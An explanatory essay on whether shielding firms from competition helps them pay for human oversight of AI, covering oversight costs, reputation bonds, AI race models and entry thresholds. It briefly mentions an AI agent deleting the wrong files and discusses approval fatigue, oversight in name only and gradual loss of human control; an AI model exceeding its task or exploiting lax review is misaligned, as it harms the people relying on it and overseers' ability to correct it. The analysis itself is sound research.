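# Can Market Power Protect Human Oversight of AI, and at What Risk of Concentrated Power?

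## What is human oversight, and why might market power protect it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. A bank employee who reviews a model's loan refusals is exercising oversight, and so is an engineer who watches an AI agent (a system that carries out a long task without step-by-step instructions) and halts it when it starts deleting the wrong files. Most plans for using AI safely rely on oversight somewhere. But oversight takes time and money, and a firm that pays for it may have to compete with one that doesn't. One proposal is to shield firms from some of that competition so that they can afford to keep people in charge. The worry is that this leaves AI in the hands of fewer people.

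### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as an organisation deliberately assigning particular people to monitor a system and to intervene when professional judgement, a set standard or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the individual overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. If any of these is missing, the oversight doesn't work. For economic purposes, both definitions require people with the information, time and authority to check, correct or stop what an AI system does, and a firm has to pay for all three.

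How much it pays depends on where the people stand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out three positions:

- In the loop, a person approves each decision. This is the strongest control and the slowest, and it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.
- On the loop, a person watches and steps in on exceptions, which works only as long as the person stays alert.
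- Over the loop, people set objectives and review overall results. This is cheap at scale, but harm to any one individual comes to light late.

A firm can mix them, for instance by having staff approve only loans above a certain size. The first position is mostly unavailable with agents, because nobody can approve every action in a task that takes thousands.

Oversight can also exist in name only. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users click through an agent's requests without much attention, and note that agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. A firm under pressure can therefore keep its reviewers, triple their caseload, and still describe its process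 as human-reviewed. Any scheme to protect oversight has to cover the cost of meaningful review.

### What it costs, and which firms pay

Reviewers' wages are the visible cost of human oversight, but delay often costs more. Fortune (2019) reported that MYbank, a Chinese online lender, had lent to nearly 16 million small companies through a process that took three minutes and involved no human bankers. A lender whose staff read every file can't match that speed, whatever it pays them. A firm also loses sales when a reviewer blocks them or when it holds back a product it can't supervise.

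These costs fall on the firms that build AI models and on the much larger number that use them. The EU's AI Act separates the two in its article on human oversight. In the European Commission's text of July 2026, the company that provides a high-risk system must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the company that uses it, or do both. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

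Developers face a related burden that researchers call an alignment tax, which is anything extra they spend or give up to make an AI system behave as people intend. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, divides it into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Its example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney at release and was less widely adopted than either, though the essay notes that the products also differed in other ways. The tax can also be negative, as when most of OpenAI's customers preferred the aligned version of its early language model to the raw one.

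The distinction between firms that build AI and firms that use it matters because protecting one kind from competition does little for the other. Three AI developers that face little competition could sell the same model to a thousand lenders that compete fiercely with each other, and those lenders might still lay off their human reviewers.

### Two lenders

Suppose two lenders use the same AI model to decide on loans. (The figures are invented.) Finding an applicant, running the model and servicing the loan costs each lender $200 per applicant, including an ordinary return for investors. The first lender follows the model's recommendations without review. The second pays a reviewer $60 an hour to spend 20 minutes on each file, which raises its cost to $220 per applicant. Review also takes a day or two, and 12 of every 100 good applicants accept a faster offer elsewhere. The second lender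 therefore spends $22,000 on those 100 applicants but makes only 88 loans, at a cost of $250 per loan.

The first lender spends $50 less per loan. Only $20 of that difference is the reviewer's time on the loan itself, and the other $30 is money spent on applicants who left.

Suppose the errors that reviewers catch save the second lender $10 a loan in defaults and complaints, so that its net disadvantage is $40. If borrowers can switch easily, the price of a loan settles near $200, and the second lender loses about $40 on each one. It can dismiss its reviewers, shrink to the few customers who will pay extra for a human decision, or lose its investors. Economists call this selection. The firms that remain in a market are the ones whose costs the price will cover, and this can happen even if nobody believes that review is a bad idea.

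The argument depends on that net figure of $40. If the reviewers had saved the lender $60 a loan, selection would have favoured them. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) similarly argues that company boards will remain essential as long as people are at least competitive with machines at tasks that include monitoring. Selection removes oversight whose benefits go to someone other than the company paying for it. For example, a sound borrower whom the model wrongly refuses suffers a loss, but very little of it appears in the lender's accounts.

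Actual lending partly fits the story. In a randomised experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting produced loan profits 10.2% higher than human underwriting and default rates 6.8% lower. People did worst on the riskier and more complex loans, where one might have expected them to help. The experiment didn't test machines whose decisions people review, however, so we can't infer from it what the second lender's reviewers are worth. Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies AI models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans in the second quarter of 2026 needed no human involvement on its side, though people may still watch the overall results.

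However, Khoei observes that lenders differ widely in how much they automate, and that some still rely mainly on human decisions despite evidence that automation is profitable. Evidently, either competition is slow to drive these lenders out, or they have advantages that the simple argument omits.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI, as small improvements make AI a better substitute for human work and judgement in one role after another. In the economy, they argue, companies that keep strict human oversight face a "significant competitive disadvantage" against those that give it up. They add that AI labour may become too fast, vast and complex for people to oversee, in which case even a firm willing to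 keep oversight would struggle to do so.

How quickly this happens depends on the size of the cost advantage, and there is reason to expect that advantage to grow. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling when computing power and accumulated knowledge increase. The cost of checking the result can't fall nearly as far, because human time and attention limit it. As this gap widens, they argue, it becomes "privately rational" for a firm to deploy systems that nobody has verified, while the risk falls on everyone else. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, since people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI takes over. The argument is theoretical and assumes that AI can't do most of the checking reliably. Catalini and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that AI checkers may share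 the blind spots of the systems they check.

### The case for shelter

A firm has market power when it can keep its price above its cost without losing most of its customers. The gap between price and cost is its markup. Rent is profit beyond what the firm needs to stay in business, and market power makes it possible.

Suppose the lender with reviewers becomes the only one in its region and charges $260 a loan. Applicants who would have left for a faster offer now have to wait, so the $30 cost of delay disappears. The lender's cost is $220 less the $10 that the reviewers save, or $210. The markup is $50, about 19% of the price, and all of it is rent, because the $200 already included the investors' return. Market power has supplied the money for review and also made review cheaper, since slowness costs a firm much less when no one nearby is faster. But the lender could still make another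 $10 a loan by firing the reviewers, and nothing in the example prevents it.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge stated the general argument in *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023): "An oligopoly can pay an alignment tax; a competitive equilibrium cannot." An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers. A competitive equilibrium here is the state in which rivalry has pushed prices down to cost, leaving no surplus. Millidge was mainly worried about selection among AI systems, which can copy themselves easily and specialise to fill every profitable niche. The essay recommends "high concentration and consolidation of AI models" to counter this.

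Applying the sentence to oversight instead of alignment takes some care, because the costs grow differently with size. A developer pays much of its alignment tax once per model and can spread it over millions of users, so a larger developer pays less per user. The lender has to pay its reviewers for every loan, so size helps it far less and it needs the markup to cover the cost.

Five weeks earlier, in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), Millidge had questioned how tight competition in AI would be. He argued that the view that firms can't tolerate even a small tax assumes an efficient market, and he expected the contest between Google and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership to settle into a "cosy and slow oligopoly". *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is less optimistic, and guesses that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. Both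 essays also mention the option of imposing the burden on every firm at once. In the example, a law that made both lenders hire reviewers would close most of the gap without creating a monopoly, provided that the authorities could enforce it and that no lender outside its reach could serve the same borrowers.

Where no such rule exists or holds, the argument is that shelter, meaning anything that shields a firm from competition, could protect oversight. Shelter takes four main forms.

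Dominance is a large and lasting share of a market. It can come from a firm's scale, its data or its customers' reluctance to switch. Because nobody grants dominance, nobody can attach conditions to it, and a firm may eventually lose it. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, finds AI's effect on competition "highly context-dependent". It says AI can help newcomers by reducing the scale a firm needs to operate efficiently, but unequal access to data can hold them back.

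A licence keeps out firms that lack official permission, and the authority can make human review a condition of granting it. A regulated monopoly goes further by having one firm supply the whole market. As with many electricity networks, a public body sets prices to cover the firm's approved costs plus a permitted return, so customers pay the reviewers' wages through their bills. The last form is a permitted agreement, in which competitors promise one another to keep human oversight. Agreements among rivals are usually legally suspect, but the law allows this one.

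### The objection

All four arrangements concentrate power, meaning that few people can make decisions that others can't check or reverse. Dominance gives those decisions to the managers of one company. Licensing shares them between officials and the firms that already have licenses, and a regulated monopoly leaves them with a single supplier and whoever sets its prices. Companies legally allowed to agree on oversight have regular opportunities to agree on other things. In each case customers find it harder to leave, which weakens one of the ordinary checks on a firm that behaves badly. The reviewers are also the firm's own employees, so if the people who run it want the AI to do something harmful, the staff responsible for stopping it work for them.

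Millidge's essay calls alignment "the method for making centralization good for humanity". But an aligned system does what somebody intends, and critics of concentration want to know who that is and who could remove them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a future in which a few people hold power from one in which power passes to AI systems and no person holds it. Supporters of shelter argue that competition could lead to the second. If it pushes every firm to drop its overseers, power may be spread across a thousand firms, but people will no longer direct them. Supporters consider a small group of identifiable people the lesser danger, because others can still bargain with them, sue them or vote in a government that restrains them. Critics doubt that this would stay true of a group that had no rivals and no longer needed many other people's labour.

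## Why might competition make firms cut safeguards, or keep them?

A firm protected from competition can afford human oversight, but it could also dismiss its reviewers and keep the money. The risk of getting caught might deter it, because a profitable firm has more to lose. Economists worked out this idea for ordinary goods around 1980, and it remains the best-developed argument that high profits protect quality.

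### Profit as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how customers can trust a seller when they can't judge quality before buying and no court will enforce the seller's promise. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the firm cheats because it makes no extra profit on future sales and so loses nothing when customers catch it and leave. A price above cost discourages cheating, because a firm that cheats gives up the extra profit on every later sale. That profit works like a bond, which is money that someone forfeits by breaking a promise.

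Suppose a firm sells one unit a year at a margin of m above its cost, including the cost of oversight. If it secretly drops oversight, it saves s this year. By next year its customers have found out, and they never return. The firm has gained s once and lost m in every later year. At an interest rate of r, a yearly payment of m starting next year is worth m/r today, so the firm keeps oversight only if

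m/r ≥ s

At an interest rate of 10%, future margins of $2 per period are worth $20 today. The firm keeps oversight if dropping it would save $15 and cuts it if dropping it would save $25. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the working paper behind a well-known 1983 article, states the same rule in terms of price, requiring a margin of at least the interest rate times the saving from cheating.

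Shapiro also shows that the bond weakens when customers are slow to notice. If they take two years to find out, the firm collects the saving twice, and the margin needed to deter a $15 saving rises from $1.50 to $3.15. If they take five years, it rises to $9.16. This is a serious problem for human oversight, which outsiders can hardly see. A borrower, for example, cannot know that the lender's reviewers now handle three times as many files.

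The bond also depends on how long the firm expects to last. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium is large enough to stop it from cheating. Customers will expect it to cheat in its final year, so the year before becomes the final one, and so on back to the present. An uncertain future does less damage, but the threat of competition can still undermine oversight before any competitor arrives. If the firm in the example had a 10% chance each year of losing its market to a newcomer, its future margins would be worth $9 instead of $20. That is less than the $15 it would save by cutting oversight, so it would no longer keep it.

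A firm may also produce more when it cheats than it ever did honestly. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will keep a firm honest unless cheating lets it add more than 20 times its honest output. Few factories could grow that much in one period, but a software firm that no longer has to wait for human reviewers might come closer.

None of this requires a monopoly. The firms in Shapiro's model are perfectly competitive, and he stresses that a good reputation need not bring market power. Customers who know what quality costs refuse to buy below a certain price, because they realise a cheaper seller must be cheating. New firms can enter, but they have to spend money building a reputation first. Klein and Leffler expect firms to spend it on things they can't resell, such as advertising or an expensive sign, until the cost of entry uses up the profit. The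 money already spent still serves as a bond.

However, this depends on customers caring about the safeguard. Borrowers who got their loans have little reason to pay extra for reviewers who protect wrongly refused applicants, or to leave if the lender cuts those reviewers. Shelter from competition could preserve the lender's margin, but the lender wouldn't lose that margin by dropping oversight, so the margin would give it no incentive to keep the reviewers.

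Someone else would have to threaten the profit, most obviously a public authority that can fine the firm or close it. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* describes how a legal penalty too small to stop fraud by itself may be enough when the firm also has high profits to protect. A legal minimum standard can also help. In Shapiro's model, it reduces the saving from cheating because the firm can no longer cut quality to the lowest level. If a minimum cut the saving from $25 to $18, a margin of $2 would again be enough to deter cheating.

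Market power does help in one case. Rasmusen (2012) shows that a firm can use its reputation for one product to vouch for another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. The firm then risks losing its monopoly profits if anything it sells is of poor quality. But the monopoly that gives it this reason to maintain quality may also let it take over the second market, because customers will trust it at a lower price than they would trust its competitors.

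### Which customers a monopolist listens to

Michael Spence, in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), explained why a monopolist may supply too little or too much quality, even when customers can see exactly what they are getting. A monopolist considering an improvement asks how much more it could charge without losing sales, which depends on the customer who is closest to not buying. Whether the improvement is worthwhile for customers as a group depends on what the average customer would pay for it.

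Suppose human review costs a monopoly lender $20 a loan. The borrower closest to leaving has a simple application and values review at $12. The average borrower has irregular income or an old debt to explain, and values it at $30. The lender can raise its price by only $12 without losing anyone, so it drops the review, even though the average borrower values it at $10 more than it costs. If the borrower closest to leaving valued review at $25 and the average borrower valued it at $15, the lender would keep it even though it costs more than it is worth to borrowers as a group.

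So we can't predict from market power alone whether quality will rise or fall. We would also have to know which customers are hardest to keep. Both calculations leave out anyone who isn't a customer.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

A large firm has another reason to be careful, since it bears more of the damage from an accident. Suppose an AI accident would cost the companies in an industry $90 million in lost sales and cost everyone else $910 million. Each of three equal firms would lose $30 million, while a sole supplier would lose all $90 million. If a $50 million precaution would prevent the accident, the sole supplier would buy it, but none of the three firms would buy it alone. If the precaution cost $200 million, the sole supplier wouldn't buy it either, even though the accident would do $1 billion of damage.

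Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, apply this reasoning to the large AI models that other companies build on. They accept that developers in a concentrated market may take more account of safety risks, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But they also warn that monopoly profits can pay for faster progress towards more powerful and riskier models, and that a rich industry can capture its regulators, so that officials serve the firms they supervise. Regulatory capture matters a great deal here because only a regulator or a court can make the sole supplier take the other $910 million into account.

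### Races between AI developers

The arguments so far concern firms that sell a product year after year. Developers of the most capable AI may be in a different position if the first to succeed gains a lasting lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this problem starts from.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team gets 0 from a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and the other teams each get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity", or how much they mind another team winning.

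Consider the case where no team knows how capable any team is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. Against this, it has made a disaster slightly more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

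s = μ/(en)

When μ and e both equal 1, a disaster occurs 50% of the time with two teams and 80% of the time with five.

Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is 0.5. When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. When μ is 5, skill matters far more than cutting corners, and the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

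In this model, a single team would take every precaution, because the only downside of precautions is falling behind rivals. A real monopolist, however, would still save money by cutting its safety staff.

Having several developers also doesn't make a race inevitable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what two developers would do if each had to be always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development carries less than about a 52% chance of disaster, both choose it. Above about 92%, both choose safety. In between, each does best by matching the other, so whether they race depends on whether they trust each other to stay safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise finds that two profit-seeking firms can slow down without a government making them. They are more likely to do so when safety research advances quickly, the danger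 is high and they care more about future profits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers might go too fast. They want to beat each other to a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of a catastrophe that would hurt all of them. In Gan's main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the speed that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

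In Gan's main scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap in risk, even if each developer still counts only its own share of the harm. In a milder scenario, where the risk at full speed is 25%, it closes 69%. These figures depend on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one.

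Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at that speed. The model shows how much each cause contributes to the pressure to race if developers do race, but it is not evidence that they will. It also doesn't make a case for monopoly in particular. A common speed limit would remove the contest while leaving three developers in place. So would immediate publication of every research finding, since no developer could then get ahead.

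*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a government that tries to produce a safe winner by making computing power cheaper for one developer only. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but may also make its system harder to keep safe. As the price the favoured developer pays approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%, because nobody else can compete and the developer can spend its resources on safety instead of performance.

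A smaller subsidy lowers safety at first when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Subsidizing the less careful developer can also be safer than subsidizing the more careful one, as in an example where one developer believes a disaster would be twice as bad as its rival does, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price for computing power. If the careful developer receives it, the rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up. Subsidizing the rival instead relieves that pressure, and the careful developer stays fairly careful anyway.

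Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove that they hold in general. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that developers want performance only to win. The patterns suggest that a slight advantage for a responsible firm may be worse than none, and that the firm needs a lead so large that its competitors give up before it is sheltered from competition. That is also the outcome that most worries critics of concentrated power.

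### Competition among firms that use AI

Most companies that use AI aren't competing for a single prize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI supplier and several competing firms that build products on its AI, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

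Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than they would if they set their budgets together to maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. When it sets its own budget, it ignores the business they lose.

The formula is simple if we assume that accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety-training data doubles. Each agency then wants an amount of data equal to

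√(bA/λ)

where b is the cost of accidents, λ is the price of data, and A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. Competition works through A. For five agencies whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), the amount comes out about 53% higher than the one that would maximise joint profit.

Still, more competitors don't necessarily produce more safety. Competition gives a firm a stronger reason to invest in safety for each dollar of sales, while leaving it with fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety each one wants by about 17%. Tsoy's model starts at two firms, but the same algebra implies that a single seller would want about 8% more than each of two.

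The supplier may invest too little, for a different reason. Its safety training benefits every agency, but it collects only part of that benefit because it has to bargain over its fees. In the model, making the supplier share the agencies' existing liability for accidents changes nothing, because the supplier raises its fees in response.

Tsoy and the race models disagree because they assume different things about what firms are competing for and who suffers from an accident.

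| Model | What firms compete for | What safety costs a firm | Who suffers from an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Being first | A lower chance of winning | Every team |
| Jensen and colleagues | A single prize | Computing power it could spend on performance | Every developer |
| Gan | A prize for arriving early | Slower research | Every developer |
| Tsoy | Sales in a shared market | Money for training data | The firm whose product failed |

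Safety makes a firm less competitive in a race and benefits everyone, whereas in Tsoy's market it makes a firm more competitive and the firm itself gets the benefits. If the general public bore the accident costs instead of the agency, the agency would no longer have a reason to invest in safety.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that decline steadily with more training. This matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has no reason to count the full cost of a catastrophe. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't give any firm a large enough cost advantage to drive out the others, but supporters of shelter fear that it will. And safety training is a one-off cost, while human review is an ongoing one. Tsoy's result is therefore a good reason to expect a travel agency to fix an embarrassing chatbot, but a much weaker reason to expect a lender to keep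 reviewers whose work mainly protects applicants it rejects.

### Evidence from banks and garages

Economists have looked for the same effects in older industries, for instance by asking whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. The best-known test of the bond argument comes from American banking. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley tried to explain why bank failures rose from about ten in 1980 to around 200 a year by the end of the decade. The government insured most deposits, so savers had little reason to avoid a reckless bank. Keeley argued that banks had avoided excessive risk while the law limited competition, because limited competition made their charters (their licences to operate) valuable and a failed bank lost its charter.

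For example, a hypothetical bank has $4 of its shareholders' money and can take a gamble equally likely to gain or lose $10. If it loses, the shareholders lose their $4 and the insurer covers the rest, so on average they gain $3. If failure also costs them a charter worth $8, they would lose $1 on average, so they refuse the gamble. If new competition then halves the charter's value, they would gain $1 on average, so they accept it.

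Keeley tested this on large American bank holding companies from the early 1970s to 1986. He measured market power by comparing what investors thought a bank was worth with the value of the assets in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer. This fits the bond argument well, although investors may also value a bank highly because its managers are good, and good managers might be cautious with or without market power.

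John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this account leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more for loans, which pushes borrowers towards riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $115 or a risky one that returns $122 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it owes the bank $105, the safe project leaves it $10 and the risky one leaves $8.50 on average. If it owes $112, the safe project leaves $3 and the risky one leaves $5 on average. The higher interest rate makes the risky project more attractive to the borrower, and so makes the loan riskier for the bank. This theoretical argument doesn't refute Keeley's data, but it shows that market power can raise some risks while lowering others.

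A dominant AI supplier might have plenty of money for its own oversight while charging its customers so much that they cut theirs. As in banking, looking only at the supplier would miss this problem.

The evidence from vehicle testing is closer to human oversight, because the product is itself a check. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Private garages carried out the tests, and limits on what they could charge left little room to compete on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The paper concluded that competition pushed garages towards illegal leniency, since drivers want to pass and other people breathe most of the pollution.

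The study compares garages in different places and didn't assign competitors at random, so some other local difference could explain part of the pattern. But without competition, it is hard to explain why strict garages lost more customers where drivers had more alternatives. In Klein and Leffler's bond argument, customers leave a firm that drops its safeguards, but these drivers left garages that kept them. An AI company would face the same pressure to cut safeguards if its users preferred an agent that never stopped to ask a person for approval.

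## How big a cost advantage lets an entrant without oversight displace a dominant firm?

A dominant firm sheltered from competition can pay for human oversight only while it stays in business. It could lose its market to an entrant, a newcomer that sells the same service without paying anyone to check it. Tsoy's result that competition can encourage safety assumes that no firm's costs are far enough below the others' to drive them out. Economists studying inventions worked out how large a cost advantage that takes.

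### Drastic cost reductions

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) considers an industry of competing firms that all produce at a unit cost of c. An inventor finds a cheaper method and licenses it to them. The inventor would like the price to be what a monopolist using the new method would charge, but it can't rise above c because firms can always go back to the old method. If the monopoly price is below c, the old method doesn't limit what the inventor can earn, and Arrow calls the cost reduction drastic.

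The same test applies to an entrant facing a dominant firm, because the dominant firm can't charge less than its own unit cost for long. A cost reduction is drastic if the entrant's monopoly price is below the dominant firm's unit cost.

Suppose a dominant firm sells market reports that AI drafts and people check. Each report costs the firm c = 60 dollars, including the checking. Customers buy Q reports a day when the price is P = a − Q, with a = 100, so nobody pays more than $100, and each $1 cut in price sells one more report a day. The firm's daily profit is (P − c)(a − P), which is zero when P equals c or a and highest halfway between them. The firm therefore charges $80 and sells 20 reports a day, for a daily profit of $400.

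An entrant without checkers has a lower unit cost, k. Its monopoly price is halfway between a and k, so the reduction is drastic when

(a + k)/2 ≤ c

which rearranges to

c − k ≥ a − c

In the example, the entrant has to cut the cost of a report by at least $40, or two-thirds, to $20 or less.

Another common assumption is that demand has a constant elasticity e, so a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by about e%. The entrant's monopoly price is then k × e/(e − 1), and the saving must be at least 1/e of the dominant firm's cost. That is 50% when e is 2 and 25% when e is 4. The straight-line example follows the same rule, since its elasticity at a price of $60 is 1.5, and 1/1.5 is two-thirds.

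The elasticity here is that of demand in the whole market, not demand for one firm's product. A modest cost saving can be drastic if a small price cut brings in many new buyers, but almost no saving is large enough to be drastic if customers need the service almost regardless of price.

### Competition below the threshold

A smaller cost advantage can still do a lot of damage, depending on how the firms compete. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given, and the price settles at the level where customers will buy the total. The model suits industries where firms need time to add capacity.

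The dominant firm's best output is half of a minus both its unit cost, c, and the entrant's output. The entrant follows the same rule, using its own unit cost, k, and the dominant firm's output. If both firms follow this rule, the dominant firm produces (a − 2c + k)/3, and its profit is the square of that output.

| Entrant's unit cost | Price | Dominant firm's daily output | Dominant firm's daily profit | Entrant's daily profit |
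|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | $80 | 20 | $400 | – |
| $60 | $73 | 13.3 | $178 | $178 |
| $50 | $70 | 10 | $100 | $400 |
| $40 | $67 | 6.7 | $44 | $711 |
| $20 | $60 | 0 | $0 | $1,600 |

The dominant firm stops selling at the same point where the cost reduction becomes drastic. An entrant with a cost of $50 leaves the firm still selling, but with a quarter of its old profit. More than half of the lost profit is due to having a competitor at all, since even an entrant with no cost advantage cuts the profit to $178.

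These profits don't include fixed costs. If the dominant firm also spent $120 a day on training and managing its checkers, however many reports it sold, the entrant at $50 would push it into a loss. The entrant would then need to save only $10 a report, rather than $40, to drive the dominant firm out.

The dominant firm could also respond by dismissing its checkers. If that cut its cost to $50, its profit would rise from $100 to $278. (It would gain from this even without a rival.) So an entrant can end oversight with a much smaller cost advantage than it needs to displace the firm.

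If the firms instead compete on price, and customers see no difference between their products, an entrant with any cost advantage takes the whole market. An entrant with a cost of $50 or $59 per report charges just under $60, the dominant firm's cost, and sells about 40 reports a day. Whether the cost reduction is drastic affects only the price. An entrant with a cost of $50 would prefer to charge $75, but it must stay below $60 to undercut the dominant firm. If its cost were $10, it would charge $55 even without a rival.

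AI services probably fall between the two models. A software firm can usually take on another customer quickly, which makes price competition more likely, but a shortage of computing power limits how much the firm can sell. In pure price competition, a dominant firm with checkers would need other protection, such as a product that customers prefer or obstacles that keep cheaper firms out.

### The cost of switching and entering

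We can add two obstacles to the example. Customers who change supplier spend time moving records and learning a new system, which we value at w per report. The entrant must also recover its entry cost, F, from the Q reports it expects to sell.

The dominant firm can cut its price as far as c. To win customers, the entrant has to charge less than c − w, which leaves it a margin of at most c − w − k on each report. Over Q reports, that margin has to cover F. Entry therefore pays only if

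c − k > w + F/Q

Suppose switching to the entrant costs $10 a report, entry costs $600,000, and the entrant expects to sell 40,000 reports over about three years. Entry then costs $15 a report, so the entrant's other costs must be more than $25 a report below the dominant firm's. An entrant that can save only $10 a report stays out, and the dominant firm can keep both its checkers and some of its profit.

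Now suppose AI reduces the switching cost to $4 a report and the entry cost to $200,000. The saving needed falls to $9, so the same entrant comes in. Oversight costs no more than before, but the lower switching and entry costs give it less protection.

Generative AI may lower entry costs. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) argues that a new firm traditionally has to pay for software development, marketing, legal and management skills before it can operate, and that generative AI can replace some of these skills, especially for small firms. Catalini and colleagues expect one person with AI to be able to work at the scale of a traditional startup.

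The evidence from software is less dramatic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that autonomous coding agents led developers to save 180% more code changes but publish only 30% more software releases. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks between writing code and shipping it. Across four major app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage. AI has made it cheaper to build a product, but the parts of F that come from finding customers and, in some industries, getting a licence may not fall much.

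AI could lower or raise switching costs. An AI agent could compare suppliers, transfer a customer's records and rebuild the software that connects to the old supplier, which would reduce w. But *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that an AI system's memory of its customer makes leaving harder, because the customer has to start again with a system that knows nothing about them. It predicts that this will favour leading firms, though less so where customers have a right to take their history with them.

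Size may also help a dominant firm. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents keep improving with more data, and that a firm can copy each improvement to all of its agents. If this made the dominant firm's other costs $10 a report lower than the entrant's, it would offset a checking cost of $10 a report.

### Evidence from staffing

Direct comparisons between similar firms with and without human oversight are hard to find, so we have to estimate the cost advantage from other evidence, such as staffing. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others in the same industry and cohort. All of them went through Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises new companies, between 2020 and 2024.

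The AI-native firms had 25% fewer workers. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. Investors nevertheless valued the two groups of firms about equally.

HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, a trade-press report on the research, gives raw averages of about 13 workers at AI-native firms and 42 at others. Most of that difference disappears among firms of the same kind and age. In a broader sample of venture-backed companies, the gap was only 12%. It was much larger in service industries such as healthcare and media, where AI-native firms had about 30% of their peers' headcount.

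Suppose wages are 60% of a firm's costs. A firm with 25% fewer workers then saves 15% of its costs, which is drastic only if the elasticity of demand is about 7 or more. A service firm with 70% fewer workers saves 42%, which is drastic if the elasticity is about 2.4 or more. Both savings are probably overestimates, because they leave out the cost of computing and the higher pay of senior staff.

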